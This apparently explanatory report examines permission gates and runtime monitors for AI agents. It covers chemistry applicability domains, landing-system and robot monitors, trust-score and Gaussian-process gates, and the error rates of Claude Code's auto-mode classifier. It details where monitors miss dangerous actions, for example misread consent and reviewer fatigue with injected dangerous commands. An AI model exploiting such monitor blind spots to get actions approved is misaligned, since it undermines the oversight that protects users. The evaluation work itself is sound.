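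The pattern was weaker in many of the more varied collections. It seemed strongest where similar structures tended to have similar activities. Chemists can check for this in the training set before they rely on a gate. A shop could compare pairs of past tasks in the same way, but only if its record contained some failures.

Later results vary. In *CAESAR models for developmental toxicity*, a model classified 49 test compounds correctly and nine incorrectly. The average similarity to the three closest compounds was 0.83 for the correctly classified compounds and 0.72 for the others. If both sets of scores were normally distributed, similarity would separate right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of about 0.86.

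*ToxLens* (2026) divided test molecules into four groups by their similarity to the training set. The average AUROC for predicting toxicity rose from 0.77 in the least similar group to 0.86 in the most similar. For the test of oestrogen receptor binding, it rose from 0.71 to 0.96. For the Ames test, which checks whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria, similarity made little difference. Since 0.77 is well above guessing, a gate that rejected the least similar group would discard many useful predictions.

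Similarity was much less helpful in *Predicting Micropollutant Removal in Wastewater Treatment Based on Molecular Structure*. Discarding the least similar 75% of molecules reduced the model's typical error only from 0.67 to 0.60. *Physics-Based Molecular Fingerprints from Spectral Graph Theory Provide Efficient Geometry-Aware Measures* (2026) also found distance from the training set only modestly useful for identifying unreliable predictions, but notes that it takes little compute and can be calculated before training a model.

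*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) stresses that accuracy follows such measures only on average, so a molecule with a good score can have a larger prediction error than one with a bad score. This matters less to a chemist screening thousands of molecules than to a shop deciding on one laptop.

The choice of threshold also affects how many molecules count as inside the domain. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) generated 18,992 candidate molecules with a predicted probability above 0.99. Of these, 93% were inside the domain at a similarity threshold of about 0.25, which came from the training data, but only 56% were at 0.40.

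### When nearly identical molecules behave differently

Some pairs of molecules have almost the same structure but very different properties. Chemists call these *activity cliffs*. The agent that usually left out the manager's code on refunds above $500 had the same kind of cliff in its failure function.

One form of carvone smells of spearmint, and its mirror image smells of caraway. Molecular fingerprints often don't record which mirror-image form a molecule has, so the two can have a Tanimoto similarity of exactly 1. *Review of the state of science*, a paper on predicting reproductive toxicity, warns more generally that fingerprints can miss subtle differences between very similar structures.

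*When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) reviews evidence that models are least accurate around activity cliffs, where very similar molecules differ sharply in activity. Researchers usually report a model's average error over a test set, which can hide a concentration of errors among these molecules. A similarity gate can't remove the errors, because molecules at a cliff are close to the training set. If the record includes molecules from both sides of the cliff, it may still provide a warning, because the new molecule's neighbours will differ sharply in activity.

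### Other checks that regulators make

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) tells regulators to check that the input is correct, that the substance is in the model's domain, that the individual prediction is reliable, and that it answers the regulatory question. They should normally set aside a prediction from outside the domain, with a possible exception when nobody can run the experiment but the regulator still needs a figure.

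Assessors judge reliability by how well the model predicted similar substances, preferably ones that were not in its training set. The guidance warns that a similarity index may not be enough to find them, since a molecular fragment can be very important for one property and irrelevant to another. Accurate predictions for newly measured similar substances can also make a prediction more credible when the substance is formally outside the model's domain.

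Assessors also check the prediction against what chemists know about the causes of the predicted effect. If a model predicts that a substance won't cause skin allergies, but the substance binds to proteins, a known cause of them, the prediction needs further explanation, however similar the substance is to the training set. The equivalent for a refund agent would be a rule that gift-card payments always need a closer look, because staff know why they go wrong.

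A prediction can also be too uncertain to base a decision on. If the legal limit for solubility is 0.10 milligrams per litre and an uncertain prediction is 0.09, the true value could be on either side of the limit. The shop has the same problem if it estimates the agent's failure rate at 0.4% and the gate allows 0.5%.

Model builders have not always followed the principle. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, or about 37%, did not explicitly define a domain.

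Even a well-drawn domain applies only to the property that the model predicts. In the odour study, 81% of the chemically reactive compounds that the researchers identified were inside the domain. The domain showed where the model's predictions were reliable, but not whether a compound was safe to inhale. Similarly, a record of correct refund amounts is no evidence that an agent keeps customers' addresses private.

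### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

A camera-based landing system has to find the runway in an image before it can work out the aircraft's position. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used this task to compare three kinds of monitor:

- The *operating-condition monitor* checks the aircraft's position and angle against the limits for which engineers designed the system. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway. This monitor doesn't use the image.
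- The *familiarity monitor* measures the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- The *model-error monitor* compares the network's internal numbers for each runway it detects with those from its past correct detections. It is a version of the box-drawing detector that Guérin and colleagues tested.

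The researchers trained a small network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Images of one runway are so alike that putting some in both sets would have made the test too easy. In 20% of the test images, the network did not outline the runway precisely enough to count as correct.

The table gives results per 1,000 images. The last two columns, calculated from the study's figures, show how many errors a monitor would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random, and how often the network was wrong on the images each monitor accepted.

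| Monitor | Errors caught (of 202) | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by random rejection | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 159 | 41 | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 41 | 150 | 39 | 19.9% |
| Model error | 40 | 66 | 21 | 18.1% |
| Operating conditions and model error | 74 | 203 | 56 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 82 | 17.7% |

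The operating-condition and familiarity monitors were only slightly better than random rejection. The model-error monitor caught about as many errors as either of the others, with less than half as many false rejections. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the errors but rejected 39% of the correct answers.

Adding the familiarity monitor to the other two caught 23 more errors but also rejected 108 more correct answers, and it did not lower the error rate on accepted images. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because they catch more errors together than separately, but monitors that each rejected images at random would also do this.

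### Noise, fog and blur

The familiarity monitor did better when the researchers degraded the images. They applied five kinds of degradation at three levels of severity, without changing the recorded position of the aircraft, so the operating-condition monitor could not detect any of them. These are some of the results per 1,000 images:

| Degradation | Errors | Caught by familiarity monitor | Correct answers it rejected | Caught by model-error monitor | Correct answers it rejected |
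|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 | 184 | 47 | 85 |
| Light noise | 319 | 319 | 679 | 39 | 114 |
| Medium out-of-focus blur | 421 | 421 | 579 | 94 | 116 |
| Light fog | 242 | 89 | 311 | 50 | 76 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 386 | 60 | 134 | 62 | 108 |

The familiarity monitor rejected every image with heavy noise, which was sensible because the network was wrong on 82% of them. It also rejected nearly every image with light noise, although the network was right on 68% of those. It missed most of the network's errors on images with medium frosted-glass blur, perhaps because that blur changes the four measured properties less than noise does.

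For each kind and level of degradation, the share of the network's errors that the monitor caught was within 5 percentage points of the share of all images it rejected. So the monitor could recognize many bad conditions, but it could not tell which images the network would get wrong within a given condition. This fits the warning in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous.

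Under heavy noise, the model-error monitor caught 47 errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 108. This may be because the monitor examines only the runways that the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly unfamiliar images first and using the model-error monitor on the rest. They conclude that the monitors still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

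### Checking that the model has what it needs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether the features a landing model relies on are present. Their model locates the four corners of a runway. They broke its internal numbers down into 512 recurring patterns, some of which respond to recognizable things such as runway markings.

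The images came from four sources with different visual styles, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. The researchers assumed that patterns equally common in all four sources reflected the runway, and that patterns concentrated in one or two reflected style. By their measure, 82% of the network's reliance was on the runway patterns.

The monitor then checks which patterns occur in a new image. Each useful pattern raises the score, and an image with no useful patterns fails. With only 34 of the 512 patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96.

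However, the test compared images that contained the runway with images cropped to leave out all four of its corners, so it shows that the monitor can detect when the task is impossible, but not that it can detect when the model will get a possible task wrong. An error of more than two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres, and the network's average error was 4.4 pixels even on images that contained the runway. Relying on the right features also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A version of the network without pretraining relied on runway patterns almost as much (80%), but its median error was 3.2 pixels instead of 1.9.

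A similar gate for the laptop refund could check that the agent has retrieved the gift-card balance and the shipping record. It would block a refund issued without them, but would not detect an incorrect split of the money between the gift card and the bank card.

### Comparing a robot's successive plans

A monitor that runs during a task can also use the robot's behaviour. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents one called Sentinel for robots controlled by *policies*, which are neural networks that learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images into movements.

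These policies plan several movements ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so a program can compare the movements planned for the same moments. Two good plans may differ by chance, for instance if a robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Sentinel's consistency detector therefore samples many plans each time and measures how much the whole set has changed. It adds up these changes during the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. A robot that keeps switching between left and right will soon trigger the alarm.

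Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and 10 for a real one. This limits false alarms to a chosen rate as long as new runs come from the same mix as the calibration runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar conditions. With only 10 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee in general is 1 in 11.

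A robot can also fail while acting consistently, for example by standing still. To catch this, Sentinel sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, and prompts it to judge whether the robot is making progress. Answers from GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average, so Sentinel relies on the consistency detector for failures that need a quick response.

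In one simulated task, two robot arms had to close a box. They succeeded only 41% of the time with boxes unlike those in the demonstrations. The table compares Sentinel and its parts with detectors that measured how much the camera images resembled those from successful runs. The last column combines the results for familiar and unfamiliar boxes.

| Detector | Failures caught, unfamiliar boxes | Successes flagged, unfamiliar boxes | Accuracy, all boxes |
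|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity (three versions) | 100% | 100% | 78–79% |
| Consistency of plans | 99% | 7% | 96% |
| Vision-language model with video | 69% | 5% | 87% |
| Sentinel (consistency and video) | 100% | 10% | 91% |

The similarity detectors flagged every run with an unfamiliar box, so they could not predict which of those runs would fail. Used as a permission gate, they would have sent every unfamiliar box to a person, including the 41% that the robots closed correctly. In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, embedding similarity did well because the unfamiliar scenes happened to be the ones where the policy failed.

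The consistency detector caught only 44% of failures on simulated tasks where the main problem was lack of progress. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93% and increased false alarms by 7 percentage points. The video was essential. When GPT-4o had only a single image in the box-closing task, it flagged every successful run as a failure.

In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failed runs and wrongly flagged one of the 10 successful ones. By the clean-record formula, a monitor that catches 10 out of 10 failures could still miss up to 26% of them in the long run. Agia notes that guaranteeing a detection rate would require calibrating the monitor on failed runs as well as successful ones.

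Sentinel detects failures as they happen, after an average of about 10 seconds in the chair task. That would be too late for a refund, which takes only one action to issue. A shop could adapt the idea by asking the agent to propose the refund several times without paying it, and sending the request to a person if the proposals differ. The shop would have to test whether disagreement predicts wrong refunds, and the check would miss a mistake that the agent made every time.

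### Where the gates worked

The gates worked best when the system and its surroundings changed little. A molecule's toxicity doesn't change from year to year, so old measurements remain useful. Agia's robots used the same policies in calibration and testing. Refund agents and the requests they receive change much faster.

The measure also had to reflect the cause of failure. In chemistry, similarity was a good guide for oestrogen receptor binding but a poor one for the Ames test. Comparing successive plans caught erratic robots but missed many that were making no progress. In the landing test, the monitor built from the network's own correct answers was the most efficient on ordinary images.

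Researchers could discover these results because they could check the outcomes. A laboratory can measure a molecule's properties, the position of a simulated runway is known, and anyone can see whether a box is closed. A shop can check a refund against its policy, but some mistaken refunds are never discovered.

The consequences of a rejection also differ. A chemist who sets aside a prediction can often run an experiment instead, but a landing system that rejects two images in five may be unusable. The shop is closer to the chemist's position because it can have a $2,000 refund reviewed for $10, so it can tolerate a gate that rejects many good cases.

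## How could a permission gate weigh evidence from similar tasks?

Most agents do several kinds of work, so their reliability records mix results that are relevant to a new task with results that aren't. A permission gate can pool all the results into one score, keep a separate record for each kind of task, or weight each past result by its similarity to the new task.

Suppose a shop's agent has completed 900 order look-ups and 90 small card refunds without a mistake. A customer now wants a $200 refund split between a gift card and a bank card, which the agent has never done. A review costs $10 and a wrong refund loses $200, so the agent may act alone if its chance of success is at least 95%. The gate demands 95% confidence of that. If it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after n clean results

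lower bound on the success rate = 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

The decision depends on what goes into n:

| What the gate counts | Clean results | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent has done | 990 | 0.997 | Allow |
| All refunds | 90 | 0.968 | Allow |
| Split-payment refunds only | 0 | 0.050 | Ask |
| Small refunds, at similarity 0.9 | 81 | 0.964 | Allow |
| Small refunds, at similarity 0.2 | 18 | 0.854 | Ask |

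### One score for the whole agent

The gate allows the refund mainly because the pooled record includes 900 look-ups, which involve no payment. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a security system that uses this kind of score. Each agent starts at 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomalous outcome cuts the score by 30%. With the default settings, an agent loses permission to write data after two anomalies in a row, and the system isolates it after three.

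One anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and it takes 79 normal outcomes to restore it. The formula doesn't require those outcomes to come from similar tasks, so 79 normal look-ups could make up for a botched refund. Pooling outcomes across tasks makes more sense as a defence against attackers. A hijacked agent is dangerous at every task, so odd behaviour during a look-up is a good reason to stop its refunds too.

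Scores of this type are also easy to misread as success rates. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) computes its score from running counts of successes and failures, gives older results less weight, and can give each failure extra weight. If failures count three times, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at a score of 0.75. To reach 0.95, it would need to succeed about 98.3% of the time. The extra caution may be sensible, but a shop that has used its costs to work out a 95% success threshold can't compare that threshold with such a score.

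### A separate record for each kind of task

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping a separate record for each class of action, without counting evidence from one class toward another. In Jarmak's example, hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace a system's passwords and keys. A rate combined across classes can also stay level while the agent gets better at one kind of action and worse at another.

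*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that share a memory and sometimes write contradictory facts to it. The paper's software keeps a trust score for each agent in each domain. An agent with a long record in coding starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine, whatever its overall average. This limits how far a compromised agent can use a reputation from one domain in another. If an agent stops working in a domain, its score there moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

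In a synthetic test, the researchers replaced the recorded trust scores with a fixed 0.5. The share of conflicts that the software settled fell from 58% to 33%, and its accuracy on the conflicts it settled fell from 69% to 63%. The records were informative, at least in this test. The researchers did not compare separate records with a pooled one.

Keeping a separate record for each category leaves little evidence in each one. If the 90 small refunds fall evenly into nine categories, each category has ten clean results and a lower bound of 0.76, so the gate requires approval for all of them. Each category needs 58 clean results to pass, or 522 in total. Jarmak accepts that some rare, high-consequence actions will never qualify for autonomy this way, even if every observed outcome is clean.

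Separate records also run into the reference class problem. In the table above, the same request passes as a "refund" and fails as a "split-payment refund". A shop can therefore reduce the number of reviews by merging two categories, even if the agent hasn't improved.

In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent progresses separately in each skill, from observing, to drafting in isolation, to drafting for a person's approval, to acting alone. Most promotions require a person's authorization and a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. Read literally, the last condition would bar an agent from promotion if its work had never needed correcting, because its rate can't fall below zero.

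### Counting each result by its similarity

Statisticians who monitor side effects in two groups of patients face the same choice between pooling and separate records, and some have proposed compromises in which each group's results inform the estimate for the other. Goetschalckx, Poupart and Hoey, in *Continuous Correlated Beta Processes*, give a simple way to do this for any number of tasks. A function called a *kernel* assigns every pair of tasks a weight K between 0 and 1. For a new task x, the gate computes

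successes = 1 + the sum of K(past task, x) over past successes
failures = 1 + the sum of K(past task, x) over past failures

The 1 in each line represents an initial assumption that every success rate is equally likely. The two totals define a *beta distribution*, which gives the probability of each possible success rate. The gate calculates its lower bound from this distribution.

At similarity 0.9, the 90 small refunds count as 81 successes. The bound is 0.05^(1/(81+1)), or 0.964, so the gate allows the split refund. At similarity 0.2, they count as 18 successes, the bound falls to 0.05^(1/(18+1)), or 0.854, and the gate requires approval. The decision changes at a similarity of about 0.64. Failures are also weighted by similarity. If the agent had also failed at one earlier split refund, that failure would count in full, and the bound at similarity 0.9 would drop from 0.964 to 0.944, so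 the gate would require approval.

The permission therefore depends on whether a similarity is above or below 0.64, so the shop needs a way to estimate that similarity. It can't simply use the cosine similarity of two embeddings, since similarity in meaning can be a poor guide to difficulty. The kernel has to measure how much evidence a result on one task provides about the other.

Goetschalckx and colleagues found that the choice of kernel matters a great deal. They used their method to recognize handwritten digits and varied the kernel's width, which determines how fast the weight falls with distance. The method misread 11% of new digits with the width that best fitted the training data, but only 3% with a different width. They advise choosing the width using examples held back from training.

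This advice could backfire for the shop, because its record is clean and its held-back tasks would all be successes. The kernel that predicts successes most confidently gives every pair of tasks a weight of 1, so tuning on those tasks would turn the weighted record back into a pooled one.

Many small weights can also add up to open the gate. Suppose the kernel gives order look-ups a similarity of 0.05 to the split refund. The 900 look-ups then count as 45 successes. Together with the 18 from small refunds at similarity 0.2, they raise the bound from 0.854 to 0.954, and the gate opens. Without any look-ups, 288 successful small refunds would also open it, even if the agent would get every split payment wrong. Similarity sets how fast evidence accumulates but doesn't limit how much evidence one kind of task can provide about another. Goetschalckx and colleagues acknowledge that the method does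 not follow Bayes' rule, but argue that the alternatives are also approximate and are much slower on large records.

### A gate that learns from approvals

A *Gaussian process* is one of those alternatives, and it does impose a limit. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, uses one in a gate that learns from a supervisor's approvals and refusals. Each proposed action x has a hidden score f(x), which represents how acceptable the supervisor finds it, and

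chance of approval = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns a score of 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. The description x covers the tool, its settings, the file or database it would affect, and context such as the task and session history.

The gate sees only the supervisor's answers, never the scores. It starts from the assumption that the scores of any set of actions follow a joint bell curve, in which the kernel sets how closely two scores move together. Ou's kernel is a product:

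k = similarity of actions × similarity of contexts × closeness in time

Because the factors are multiplied, one low factor is enough to keep most evidence from carrying over. Two uses of the same tool on unrelated projects might have similarities of 1 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.1 even if the uses happen minutes apart. The time factor is e^(−t/λ) for decisions t steps apart, so an answer λ steps old keeps 37% of its weight. This lets the gate adapt when a supervisor becomes more relaxed or stricter.

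After each answer, the gate revises its estimates for all actions at once. The exact calculation has no simple solution, so Ou uses a standard approximation. For a new action it produces an expected score μ and a variance σ², which measures how unsure the gate is of that score. Then

predicted chance of approval = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Uncertainty pulls the prediction towards 50%. An expected score of 2 gives 98% if the variance is zero, but only 84% if the variance is 3. The gate allows the action if the prediction is above an upper threshold, blocks it if the prediction is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the supervisor. The prediction for a tool with no history falls between the thresholds, so the gate asks about it. If the supervisor refuses a command that deletes a database table, the prediction for a similar command that empties a table also falls.

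The correlation between two tasks limits how much evidence from one can tell the gate about the other. Suppose that scores start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the supervisor has approved so many small refunds that their score is known to be 2. If the kernel gives split refunds a correlation of 0.9 with small ones, the predicted chance of approval for a split refund is 95%. At a correlation of 0.2 it is 61%, and further small refunds can't raise it, because under the Gaussian process the score for split refunds is still mostly unknown. The correlation is an assumption, and somebody has to check it.

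### Results with a simulated supervisor

Ou tested the gate on a simulated supervisor, because no public dataset records one person's approvals over time. The simulation had 18 tools, 8 sensitivity levels for the affected resource and 7 contexts. The supervisor's trust grew with experience and reset abruptly after 750 of the 1,500 decisions. While trust was low, the supervisor also vetoed actions that were both irreversible and sensitive.

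The gate learned from the first 560 decisions. Ou tuned the two thresholds on the next 490 and kept them fixed for the last 450, while the model continued to learn. The baseline is a gate that learns about each tool separately. All figures are averages over six runs.

| Measure | Shared evidence, tuning phase | Separate tools, tuning phase | Shared evidence, final phase | Separate tools, final phase |
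|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions decided without asking | 68% | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| Accuracy of those decisions | 97.3% | 68.8% | 99.7% | 70.5% |
| False-allow rate | 2.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Ou presents the figures from the tuning phase as the main result. The final phase is the stricter test of the thresholds, and the gate with shared evidence did even better there.

Ou also calls this gate safer, but the figures hardly support that. In the tuning phase, the two gates' false-allow rates differed by 0.3 percentage points, and each varied by nearly 2 points between runs. Most of the other gate's errors were blocking actions the supervisor would have approved. That gate also never asked the supervisor in the tuning phase, so it was a weak baseline. A gate with separate records and a cautious lower bound would have asked often and made fewer mistakes.

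The most striking result was for writing a file to a test directory, an action neither gate had asked about before. The gate with shared evidence decided correctly 98.7% of the time, against 66.7% for the gate with separate tools. The second figure has a standard deviation of 47.1 points, which is what six runs would produce if the gate was always right in four and always wrong in two. So the comparison rests on one action and, for the weaker gate, about six independent outcomes, though it does illustrate how similarity can fill a gap in a record.

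Ou wanted the gate to save the supervisor time by referring only about 10–15% of actions to them, but it referred about 32% in the tuning phase and 36% in the final one. Its predicted probabilities were also off by about 19 percentage points on average, mainly because its predictions for unfamiliar actions were underconfident. Errors of that size don't matter much for sorting actions into three groups, but they rule out a threshold such as the 99.5% needed for the $2,000 laptop refund.

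A gate learned slightly faster by asking about random actions than by asking about the most uncertain ones, the opposite of what Ou had expected. With the same number of questions, the gate that asked at random decided 78.4% of actions correctly, compared with 76.5% for the one that asked about uncertain cases. Random questions also did slightly better in simulations where the supervisor's trust never reset. Once the gate becomes confident about a kind of action, it stops asking, so only random audits would show that the supervisor has changed their mind.

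All of these results come from a simulation that suits the model. The simulated supervisor's approvals follow the same formula that the gate is built on, and the kernel compares actions by risk features that help determine those approvals, such as whether an action is reversible. The gate had to learn the veto and the changes in trust, but similar actions mostly got similar answers because Ou built the simulation that way. The study shows that the method works when the similarity measure is roughly right, but not how often a real measure would be roughly right.

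### Approval is not reliability

Like a competence-aware system, Ou's gate learns what a person will approve rather than what the agent does well. Suppose a supervisor sees "refund $200 to this customer" and approves because the claim is valid, but the agent then puts the whole amount on the bank card when it should have split the refund. A hundred such approvals would teach the gate to allow split refunds, even though the agent gets them wrong every time. A supervisor may also refuse to let an agent delete old records, although the agent would do it perfectly, because nobody could undo a mistake. Approvals thus reflect a judgement about what is at stake, which a success rate does not.

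*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users are much less willing to grant permissions after an agent makes a mistake. But people also carry impressions from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures, and its accuracy differed between tasks. Participants whose estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, they adjusted their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

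People also extend trust based on how similar tasks are. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a household robot succeed or fail at two tasks and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. On average, their trust in the robot to do another task differed from their trust in it to do the observed task by 0.28 points when the tasks were in the same category and 1.78 points when they were not. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar pattern with language models. Knowing whether two questions came from the same test helped them predict whether an answer to one would change someone's mind about the other (AUROC 0.69, against 0.60 without that information).

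Soh and colleagues then predicted people's trust in tasks they had not seen. One of their models, a Gaussian process that compared task descriptions, did better than earlier models that gave the robot a single trust score. This is some evidence that a kernel can capture human trust. It also suggests a risk in validating a similarity measure against approvals. If reviewers approve a split refund because it looks like an ordinary one, a measure that rates the two as alike will predict the approvals well, but the shop will have learned only that its reviewers share the measure's assumption.

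Jarmak proposes recording approvals, changes and outcomes separately. A reviewer might approve every database query only after correcting its date range. The approval rate would be 100%, even though the agent would get the date range wrong every time it acted alone. Weber and Taneja recommend planting occasional test cases to find out whether reviewers are still checking.

A shop could also keep Ou's method but label each past refund by whether an audit found it correct, instead of whether a supervisor approved it. The same calculation would then estimate the chance of success, and the shop could set the threshold from its own costs. It would have far fewer labels, since audits take more work than approvals.

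### Gates based on complexity

A gate can avoid pairwise similarity by ranking tasks from simple to complex. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, define an agent's level of autonomy as the most complex level of task at which its success rate reaches a chosen target H:

autonomy = the largest k for which success rate(k) ≥ H

Complexity here is the number of steps in a task, which a program works out by grouping an agent's clicks and commands into small goals. In a check of this scale, a language model compared tasks from neighbouring levels and rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

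Success should fall as steps accumulate, because each step adds a chance of error. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it succeeds on 95.1% of five-step tasks and 94.1% of six-step tasks. With a target of 95%, its autonomy level is therefore five. In the researchers' data, success on software tasks dropped sharply as complexity increased.

The formula returns the highest level that passes, even if a lower level fails. An agent with success rates of 99%, 90% and 96% on tasks of one, two and three steps would get level three, although it misses the target on two-step tasks. A gate should require every level up to k to pass. The gate also has to estimate the number of steps before the agent starts, whereas Wang and colleagues count them from completed runs.

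Wang and colleagues suggest splitting tasks above an agent's level into simpler parts. This helps if someone checks the work between parts. Without a check, two five-step halves that each succeed 95.1% of the time give a 90.4% success rate for the whole, the same as one ten-step task.

For the split refund, a complexity gate in effect sorts tasks into categories by length. Dividing the money between two cards adds perhaps one step to an ordinary refund, so the gate would probably count the 90 small refunds almost in full. If the agent can't do the extra step, counting steps won't reveal that.

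An agent can also fail at simple tasks after succeeding at complex ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people treat failures on simple tasks as a stronger warning than failures on complex ones. They had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams and make errors on only the simplest or only the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time the tool succeeded.

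Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. If a gate assumes that an agent can do everything simpler than its hardest success, a failure on a simple task is a more serious warning than a failure on a complex one, because it contradicts that assumption. A shop would have to program the gate to react to such failures, since its reviewers may not.

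## What do permission gates in use rely on, and how well do they work?

Chemists use similarity gates routinely, and Ou has tested a Gaussian-process gate for agents in simulation. But the gates that companies run on language-model agents mostly check how much damage an action could do and whether the user asked for it. None of the company documents and surveys discussed below describes a deployed gate that compares a new task with the tasks an agent has already completed. The closest example is a research prototype for coding agents.

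### What companies deploy

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products in April 2026 for *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Sixteen let users limit where the agent can act, for example to one folder, 15 asked for approval of individual actions, and 14 let users write rules. The survey found no product that adjusted its approval requests to the risk of each action. Wang, Li and Tian also concluded that no deployed system relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That conclusion was already out of date, because Anthropic had released a gate of roughly that kind in March, and OpenAI released one in April.

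Many coding agents let users approve a group of commands at once, which amounts to a crude similarity measure. For example, a user can allow every command that begins with "python", even though a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and many of the rules were this broad. OpenAI found the same habit among a sizeable minority of its own staff.

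Meta's gate is closer to keeping a separate record for each kind of task. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RACER, an agent that makes well-defined changes to code, such as removing parts that no longer do anything. About 3,000 of its changes enter Meta's software each week, 59% of them without human revisions. Meta can enrol particular RACER procedures in a second system, RADAR, which can then accept a change from those procedures without human review if the change passes all of RADAR's safety checks.

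### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented gate is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a second language model makes these decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

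Many actions never reach the second model. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project folder because users can review those edits and undo them. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the second model. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it evaluates the action again, reasoning step by step.

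The classifier has more than 20 rules about what to block, including irreversible deletion, sending private data outside the company and switching off logs. It also checks whether the user authorized the action. For instance, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a batch of them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because they might mislead it into approving something dangerous.

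A gate like this does not take the agent's record on similar tasks as input. It could check whether the shop's rules allow a $2,000 refund, but its input would include no evidence of whether the agent can split one correctly between a gift card and a bank card.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 by Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
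| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data leaks missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the full gate would stop about eight of them and 40 harmless ones. A wrongly blocked action usually does little harm, because the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the decisions. When independent researchers tested the gate on deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed a larger share of dangerous actions.

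In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated this as permission for the new one. A similarity gate could fail in the same way if it let evidence from one task count towards a similar-looking task that can do more damage. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth its side effects.

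### People and a classifier facing the same commands

In its August study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode judged the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the published totals:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
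|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have raised this only to 89.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate did not change.

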